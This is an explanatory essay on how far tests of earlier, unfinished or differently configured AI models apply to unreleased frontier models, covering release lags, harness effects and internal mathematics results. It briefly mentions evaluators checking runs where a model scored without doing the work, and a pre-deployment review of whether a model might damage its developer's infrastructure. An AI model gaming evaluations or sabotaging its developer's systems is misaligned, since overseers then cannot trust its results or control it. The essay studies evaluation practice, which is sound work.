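# Judging AI models by their earlier and unreleased versions

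## Versions of a model, and who tests them when

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each company works with a new model for weeks or months before its customers can. Some models never reach customers. Much of what governments, researchers and the public know about the risks of these models comes from tests of a different version, which may be the previous model, an unfinished copy of the new one, or the product on sale. How well the results of such tests apply depends on how the two versions differ and how fast the technology advanced between them.

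A *generation* is a new model, or a major new version, that replaces the developer's previous best. Within a generation, the developer saves the model's state many times during training. Each saved state is a *checkpoint*, and two checkpoints of one model can differ in ability. A single checkpoint can run in more than one *configuration*, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's responses) but different safeguards or a different computing budget.

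### From pretraining to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient model to follow because Anthropic published dates for it. Its *System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the usual sequence. In pretraining, the model learned from a mix of internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models. In post-training, Anthropic shaped it into an assistant meant to behave according to the company's written constitution. Along the way, Anthropic took checkpoints, which it calls "snapshots", and kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. At this stage, outsiders can test the model only if the company invites them.

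The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that only the developer can use, but here it also covers staff use after release, which is common. Widespread internal use of Mythos Preview began on 24 February 2026, after Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether an early version might damage the company's own infrastructure. Anthropic had not done this with any earlier model. Staff use is also a form of testing. Before Claude Fable 5.2 was released in November 2026, engineers used it for software migrations that had been infeasible without it, and it formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

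Outside testing usually overlaps with this period. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external evaluators, some of them government organisations. METR, a research non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, both do this kind of testing. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models for national security risks under voluntary arrangements. AI Frontiers' commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) proposes extending these arrangements to earlier stages of development. Such testing is commonly called *pre-deployment evaluation*, but "deployment" here means release to the public, so staff may have been using the model for weeks before the testing starts.

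The developer also chooses which version the evaluators get. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most evaluations itself and gave outsiders "different iterations of the model", such as versions with and without training against harmful answers.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card but opened the model only to partner organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. Those partners could therefore learn a lot about the model's cybersecurity skills but little about its other abilities. Mythos Preview never went on general sale. The public got a model of what Anthropic calls the Mythos class on 9 June, 105 days after staff first used Mythos Preview. That day, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a successor in two configurations.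 Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, went to everyone.

From that point anyone can run tests, but only on the public configuration. Fable 5's safeguards divert queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that users became convinced in July that Fable 5 had got worse, until an outside benchmarking firm found that the weights had not changed and that the safeguards were passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic measured the effect for the 5.1 pair. By paddo's account of the company's table, cybersecurity safeguards that reacted to harmless tasks lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line.

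### What the tests measure

A model's score depends partly on *elicitation*, which means the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that a tester uses to get the model's best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one procedure. The evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjust the setup on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, and people check suspicious runs for cases where the model earned the score without doing the work. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

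METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic curve to the model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t = h. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

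The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is broader because it combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic keeps its own internal version, and a point on its scale may not equal a point on Epoch's.

For safety, the most useful result is often an *upper bound*, a level of ability that the evidence shows a model does not exceed. A failed task supports an upper bound only if the elicitation was thorough, because otherwise the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold. Upper bounds matter because of *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires more safeguards or reporting. One of Anthropic's thresholds, CB-2, concerns models that could functionally replace the rare experts needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. It has no obvious numerical equivalent. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator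 Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 but asked Anthropic to make clear what kind of higher number would have counted as crossing it.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Developers seldom write one from scratch for every model. They may compare the new model with a *reference model* that they have already assessed, and reuse the earlier assessment as far as the comparison allows.

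### Three inferences from one version to another

That reuse rests on the argument that if an earlier version could not do something dangerous, the new one probably cannot either. The argument requires a limit on how much the new model has improved, which in practice comes from a trend or a margin of safety. For example, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 as evidence about "near-future models" as well as GPT-5, with some of the confidence resting on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. But trends can break, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's gains over earlier models were above the trend it had observed until then.

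An earlier model's successes are a safer guide to a new model than its failures, since a new model can usually do what its predecessor could. Behaviour changes less predictably than capability. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5, so a developer cannot assume that good behaviour in one model will carry over to the next.

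To reason from a public model to the developer's unreleased one, an outsider needs all of this and must also know, or guess, whether a stronger model exists and how long the developer has had it. METR published its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. Four days later, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, which the company later described as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. For the next six weeks, Anthropic was using a stronger model internally than its newest one on METR's public chart.

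Stix and colleagues also point out that an internal system may have different safeguards and permissions from its public counterpart, and that a company may use it for AI research. They conclude that outsiders will find it "impossible to confidently extrapolate" the risks from public evidence. This seems too pessimistic for ability alone, because outsiders can make at least a rough estimate from a trend and a plausible lag. They are probably right about risk, which also depends on what the system has access to. An evaluator can avoid this problem by working inside the company, as METR did for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

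The remaining inference is from the version that evaluators tested to the version that the developer released. It holds if nothing relevant changed between the two, which is easy to assume because they share a name. Further training can add ability, so tests of an early checkpoint may understate what the final model can do. Added safeguards generally reduce what users can get out of the model, so tests without them tend to overstate the risk.

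There is little public evidence on how much a model's checkpoints differ. A forum comment by dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives a rough estimate from a chart that METR published of Anthropic's internal index. Two unnamed models on the chart share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be checkpoints of a single model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. The pairing is a guess, and even if it is correct, one skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, can change a lot while the overall index barely moves.

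### How much a lag hides

The *release lag* is the time between a model's first internal use and its availability to the public. Its effect on public knowledge is simple to estimate. Suppose that ability doubles every d months and that a developer has had its best public model for L months. If the developer kept improving at the same pace, its best internal model is now ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

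*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, puts the doubling time for time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. If the best public model had a horizon of ten hours, the unreleased model behind it would have a horizon of roughly 22 hours. The ECI rises linearly instead. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been climbing by about 14 points a year, so a four-month lag corresponds to about 4.7 points.

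| Release lag | Hidden factor in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Hidden factor, doubling every 3.6 months | Hidden ECI points, at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 7.0 |

The seven-month column uses the pace in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025, which METR (2026) restated when it enlarged its set of tasks. As the two columns show, a lag of the same number of months matters more when progress is faster. Doubling time is in the denominator of the exponent, so halving it squares the hidden factor. A company that kept its 2024 release schedule would now be holding back a much larger difference in ability.

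These are estimates of a typical gap. New models arrive in jumps, so the true gap is small just after a release and larger just before the next. The formula also assumes the pace of progress seen in public models, so it will understate the gap if progress inside the company has sped up.

The doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would put the four-month factor between 2.0 and 2.4. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models equally has little effect on the lag formula, because it cancels out of a ratio, but it matters a great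 deal when judging whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rises with task length at a nearly regular rate, so the formula is more trustworthy for current models, which have horizons of many hours, than for those of a few years ago.

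Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures. The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can use the results in training. A four-month lag may also hide less progress in fields where answers are harder to check.

For anyone who relies on published tests, the effective lag is also longer than the release lag. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, and it lacks the capacity to cover every release. For Mythos Preview, it published a figure it labelled "early" on 8 May 2026, 73 days after Anthropic's staff started using the model. If the best time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in 73 days.

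## OpenAI's o3: the version announced and the version released

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated an internal version of o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The version it released to the public on 16 April 2025 scored far below the December figures on two prominent benchmarks. This was an exception, because the later version of a model is usually the stronger one, as with two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview.

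### The December scores

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet devised to test whether a system can solve problems unlike any it has seen. Before the demonstration, the non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested o3 on 100 unpublished tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results at two computing budgets, which OpenAI chose. At the lower budget, o3 produced six samples per task and scored 75.7%. At the higher budget, it produced 1,024 samples per task, used about 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had scored 5%.

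The preview never had a price, so its cost is uncertain. ARC Prize has revised its estimate more than once, using the prices of other OpenAI models, and now puts it at $26 per task for the lower budget and $4,560 for the higher. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the benchmark's harder successor, lists $200 and $20,000. A steadier measure is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes. The preview used about 335,000 tokens per task at the lower budget and 57 million at the higher.

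The other benchmark was FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours. In the demonstration, o3 scored slightly over 25%, while earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that o3 had reached its score in "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025), meaning that it used an unusually large amount of computation while answering. The announcement included two FrontierMath scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, but the higher one got most of the attention.

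### The April scores

ARC Prize tested o3 on ARC-AGI-1 within a week of its release. The released model had three reasoning levels, which set how long it worked on a problem. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low level and 53% at the medium level. At the medium level, o3 answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well below the preview's 75.7%.

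At the high reasoning level, the released o3 might have come closer to the preview's score, but the test was inconclusive. The model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because there were so few answers. It also found that the tasks that finished first tended to be easier, so the model would probably have scored below 82% on the full set. If it had failed all 63 remaining tasks, its score would be about 30%, and if it had solved them all, about 93%. The released o3 might therefore match the preview given enough time, though ARC Prize's comments make this seem unlikely.

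TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI published a FrontierMath score of about 10% for the released model on 18 April. Epoch AI's private question set had 290 problems at the time, according to documentation archived by Our World in Data. With that many problems, a score of 10% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a 15-point gap.

### Why the scores fell

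OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could take in images, which the preview could not, and OpenAI had fine-tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had also optimised it for speed, cost and everyday usefulness, Candid.Technology reported. OpenAI may therefore have deliberately accepted some of the loss in exchange for these improvements.

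OpenAI also trained the two versions on different data. It trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set. It did not train the released model directly on the benchmark, although that model's training data probably included some of the puzzles from the web. The 100 test tasks are separate from the training set, so the preview's training covered the puzzle format but not the test answers. ARC Prize could not measure how much this training helped because it had no version of the preview without it.

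OpenAI also confirmed that the product offered less computation per question than the preview had used. It is hard to tell how much of the drop from 75.7% to 53% this explains. A rough estimate can assume that scores rise by a fixed number of points each time computation doubles. In the preview's results, 172 times the computation added 11.8 points. At that rate, closing the 22.7-point gap would take about 20,000 times the computation, so the budget could explain only a small part of the drop. For the released model, going from the low level to the medium one added 12 points and roughly doubled the cost per task, judging by ARC Prize's cost figures for ARC-AGI-2. At that rate, about four times the computation would close the gap. Both rates could be right in their own range, because the gain per doubling probably shrinks as scores approach 100%. Separating the two causes would have required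 running both models on the same budget.

The scaffold may have caused the discrepancy, but nobody has confirmed this. Epoch AI had found a similar discrepancy with o3-mini, a smaller model in the same family, and suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computation or different questions. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as adding, "We lack full insight into their methods".

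The questions are a more definite difference, at least for FrontierMath. ARC Prize used its 100-task semi-private set both times, but Epoch AI's 290-problem set dates from 28 February 2025, after the demonstration. Candid.Technology reported that the April test used an updated version. Without a score for one model on both sets, nobody can say how much the change mattered. OpenAI also had unusual access to the benchmark. It had commissioned 300 of the questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access caused controversy in January 2025, but a score of only 25% would be surprising if OpenAI had trained the preview on the solutions.

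For FrontierMath, computing budget seems the most likely main cause of the difference in scores. The lower of the two scores in OpenAI's announcement is close to the score Epoch AI later measured. If that lower score came from an ordinary run of the preview, the two versions were about equally good at these problems, and the 25% reflects how OpenAI ran the test. For ARC-AGI-1, the preview had a larger computing budget, different weights and relevant practice, and the evidence does not show which of these mattered most.

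The difference matters for risk assessment. In April 2025, an outsider with access only to the public o3 would have measured 53% on ARC-AGI-1, although four months earlier OpenAI had shown a system that scored at least 75.7%. The lower score was accurate for the product at its standard settings, but it was a poor measure of what OpenAI could do with its own models, or of what a well-funded customer might get by running o3 many times on each question and taking the most common answer.

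### How common such gaps are

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a clearer case of one name covering two models. In April 2025 it was ranked on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, but Meta released a different version. Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Such rankings partly reward a pleasing style, which a developer can change without making the model more capable, so the LMArena result was weak evidence of the released model's abilities.

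These cases do not mean that developers' figures are generally unreliable. Epoch AI tested the best model it had from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found no statistically significant difference between its own scores and the published ones. The largest difference was for Llama 4 Maverick, which had a published score of 69.8% and scored 67% in Epoch AI's test. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the scores were 85.7% and 84.5%. Across all eight models, the published scores were on average 0.7 percentage points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

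The comparison is good evidence against large, routine exaggeration. It would have revealed a gap like o3's, but the standard errors were 2 to 3 points for each model, so inflation of less than about 4 to 6 points could go undetected. It covers only one benchmark and one model per developer. GPQA questions are short and need no tools, so scaffolds and budgets probably affect the scores less than they do on FrontierMath. Since Epoch AI tested models that were already available, its result cannot show whether an unreleased version would have scored the same.

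### The same model in two set-ups

By 2026, differences in set-up alone could produce a larger gap than the one between the two versions of o3. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests a model on unfamiliar two-dimensional games without giving it the rules or the goal. The model acts through a *harness*, ARC Prize's word for the scaffold, which determines, among other things, what the model can retain from one move to the next.

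The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two settings had tripled the score. One kept the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its software. ARC Prize replied that using the same set-up for all developers keeps the comparison between them fair.

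Both arguments are sound, and ARC Prize has since adopted two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a developer built for its own model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses on that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, using the same weights with both.

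| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points | Provider Adapter cost as a share of Standard cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 47% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 56% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 40% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 46% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 49% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 66% |

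At low effort, the choice of harness changed the score by about 80 points. The adapted set-up was also cheaper at every level, so Astra's higher scores did not come from a larger budget, whereas o3's partly did. A model that can keep its earlier reasoning does not have to work out the same game again after every move.

As a result, many reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two figures came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

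The problem persisted with the next version. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November 2026, at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but that score came from the set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. In the Standard harness the model scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This 29.7-point gap is about four times the 7.6 points that Astra gained in the Standard harness between September and November. The adapted set-up left almost no room for improvement, so nobody could tell from that score whether the new version was better.

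The standard score is better for comparing developers. The adapted score is the better starting point for an evaluator who wants an upper bound on what the model can do, because developers who build on OpenAI's models can use the same memory features. An evaluator who had seen only the 17.5% at low effort would have badly underestimated Astra.

### What a score must state

The launch of GPT-6 Astra showed how easily these details get lost. OpenAI changed several figures in its announcement within hours of publishing it, according to Forlini. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then considered changing it back, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points with the "exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation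 run", but in this case the reasoning level had more than doubled the score.

Before anyone applies a score to another version of a model, they need to know at least four things about it:

- **Version.** The score should identify the exact checkpoint or dated release and say whether the public can use it. "o3" meant one model in December 2024 and another in April 2025.
- **Budget.** This includes the reasoning level, the token limit and the number of samples per question. In its FrontierMath tests, for instance, Epoch AI ends an attempt at one million tokens.
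- **Set-up.** The harness and tools belong here, as does any training on the benchmark's own material. ARC Prize now has a policy of labelling the harness for each ARC-AGI-3 result.
- **Date.** Benchmarks change too. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records, so a score from 2025 and one from late 2026 may not refer to the same questions.

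Evaluators can often rerun a test to match a different budget or set-up, but outsiders cannot rerun it on a version that only the developer has. They could give the released o3 more attempts at each puzzle, but they could not run the December preview on the April budget, which would have shown how much the model itself had changed.

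## Mathematics results from unreleased models

Mathematicians can check a proof without running the model that wrote it. This makes proofs unusually good evidence about unreleased models, whose benchmark scores outsiders mostly cannot check. Since July 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have announced mathematical results from models that the public could not use.

### The olympiad of July 2025

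The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest where school students write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the model followed the students' rules, working in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or other tools, although OpenAI had not entered the contest.

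Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the contest's coordinators graded the solutions and confirmed that they were complete and correct. The coordinators did not examine the model or how it had produced the solutions. Google DeepMind had trained this version further on multi-step reasoning and proofs. It had also given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about olympiad questions.

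Neither company put its gold-level model on sale that summer. In a statement that a reader quoted on Redwood Research's blog, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-5 was coming soon but that OpenAI did not plan to release a model with "IMO gold level of capability for many months". He called the gold-level model experimental and said it used techniques meant for future models. GPT-5 came out in early August.

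Willison (2025) noted in *Deep Think in the Gemini app* that Google released a version of Deep Think on 1 August to subscribers of its $250-a-month plan. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* calls this version a faster "variation" of the gold-level model and rates it at bronze level on the same problems. The full version, which could take hours on a hard problem, went to a small group of mathematicians and academics. The shared name confused even Google's own Logan Kilpatrick, who announced that the gold-winning model was now in the app and then posted a correction, which Willison also recorded.

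### What the public models could do

Someone who tested only general-purpose public models that August would probably have concluded that AI fell short of a bronze medal. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, ran six of these models on the olympiad problems. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and judged a knockout tournament between them, and human experts graded the winner. GPT-5 came first with 16 points, three short of bronze. One grader looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without the selection step.

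The table compares the two best public models with the gold-level ones. The difficulty ratings come from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

| Problem | Difficulty rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gold-level models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 7 |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
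| Total, of 42 | | 16.0 | 13.3 | 35 |

Google's subscribers had access to a better model, the public version of Deep Think, which scored 60.7%, or about 25 points, on the same problems, according to TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google’s Most Advanced AI Model to Date*. Outsiders could test it only by hand, through the app, because Google offered no programming interface. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* warns that the model it assessed is not the one that won gold.

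Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the difference in ability was smaller than the difference in scores. The five solved problems had difficulty ratings of 25 or less, and Google had already announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest. No model solved the only hard problem of 2025. On this view, the gold-level models' advance was in reliability, since they had a single submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

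The scores support this argument for problems 3, 4 and 5, where at least one of the public models earned most of the points, but less well for problem 2, where neither scored anything. Even adding up the best average score by any of the six public models on each problem gives only about 20 points, just enough for bronze.

But better elicitation closed the gap. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a procedure in which a public model repeatedly checks and revises its own proofs. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the contest, so their developers cannot have trained them on the solutions. Epoch AI pointed out that the Gemini result was not preregistered, so the procedure's designers may have adjusted it to suit these problems. Even allowing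 for that, two competent evaluators could have tested the same public model that summer and one reported 13 points and the other 35.

### When public models caught up

Google brought gold-medal performance on the 2025 problems to its subscribers in February 2026, about seven months after the contest, with the upgrade announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek may have offered that level of performance earlier, with the model described in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which appeared in November 2025. That would make the lag about four months.

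Both figures are approximate. The contest date shows only that the ability existed by July, so the lag from first internal use was longer. The public match is also less certain than the original result, because by then the solutions had been online for months and could have entered the training data. Balunovic and colleagues found signs of this in another contest, the AIME. After an adjustment for difficulty, most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would suggest.

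Seven months is a fair estimate of the lag for customers who use a product as sold. By the lag formula, that means a twofold underestimate of capability at METR's older seven-month doubling time. For an evaluator prepared to build a checking procedure, the lag was close to zero.

### From contest problems to open problems

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, judged that models were then at "about the level of a contest problem". In February OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems that leading mathematicians had drawn from their own research, and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model had probably solved at least five, after withdrawing a claim to a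 sixth. Litt's assessment was therefore already out of date for at least one model that outsiders could not test.

On 20 May OpenAI announced that another internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that the public had no access to that model either.

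The shortest lag, about a month, came that summer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems, and by 1 August Willison (2026) had reported that they came from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*. The internal version may have differed from the released one, as with o3, but there is little reason to suspect a large loss of ability, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the released model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

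When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its best public model, on 3 September, it already had a stronger internal model. On 1 September, it had set that model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, the agents had solved one of them by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to break down in finite time. OpenAI published the proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, the company said that the internal model was more capable than Astra and that roughly 10,000 agents had worked in parallel.

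OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October, reports a much larger set of results from an "internal frontier model". OpenAI linked that phrase to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so this was probably the same model. The release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, drawn from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results needed only one prompt to one agent.

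OpenAI disclosed more about this work than it had about the August results. It published Lean versions of many proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, the number of problems attempted and an estimate of the computation used. It did not give mathematicians access to the model, though it said it was working on a release. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, might be that model or a descendant of it, but this is unconfirmed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra mainly as a tool for professional work.

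### Anthropic's internal Claude model

In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, but the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that. OpenAI published its own AI-written refutation of the assumption on 26 October, so at least two developers had unreleased systems capable of this within the same few weeks.

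On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported that one describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The proofs are machine-checked.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 24 days after the 3-SAT discovery. If the internal model was an early version of Fable 5.2, the public waited less than a month for a model of comparable ability. If it was a later model, the public may not have one yet. The label "internal Claude model" could refer to either, and the 3-SAT and lattice results may have come from different models.

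### What a proof leaves open

A correct proof settles that a system could produce it at least once. How often the system succeeds is a separate question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model with a one in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 63% chance of producing at least one proof in 10,000 independent attempts. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's 10,000 agents were not independent attempts at one problem. But it shows why a proof is little evidence of reliability unless the developer also reports its failures.

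Willison noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried besides the ten in its August results. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledging that there had been failures. In October the company did say how many problems it had tried, which works out to one group of results for every 11 problems. This is not quite a success rate, because a group can cover several problems and some papers make only partial progress. OpenAI also chose the problems. First Proof is better evidence in this respect, because outsiders fixed the problems in advance, but it had only ten problems, and five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

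Cost varied even more. TechSpot reported that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes but less than $2,000 on each of the August results. The average October result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy. That figure excludes failed attempts. If they used as much computation as successful ones, each group of results took the equivalent of about 32 hours. This is still a small amount, and probably the most informative number in the release, because it suggests that OpenAI did not need an extraordinary budget to get research-level results from this model.

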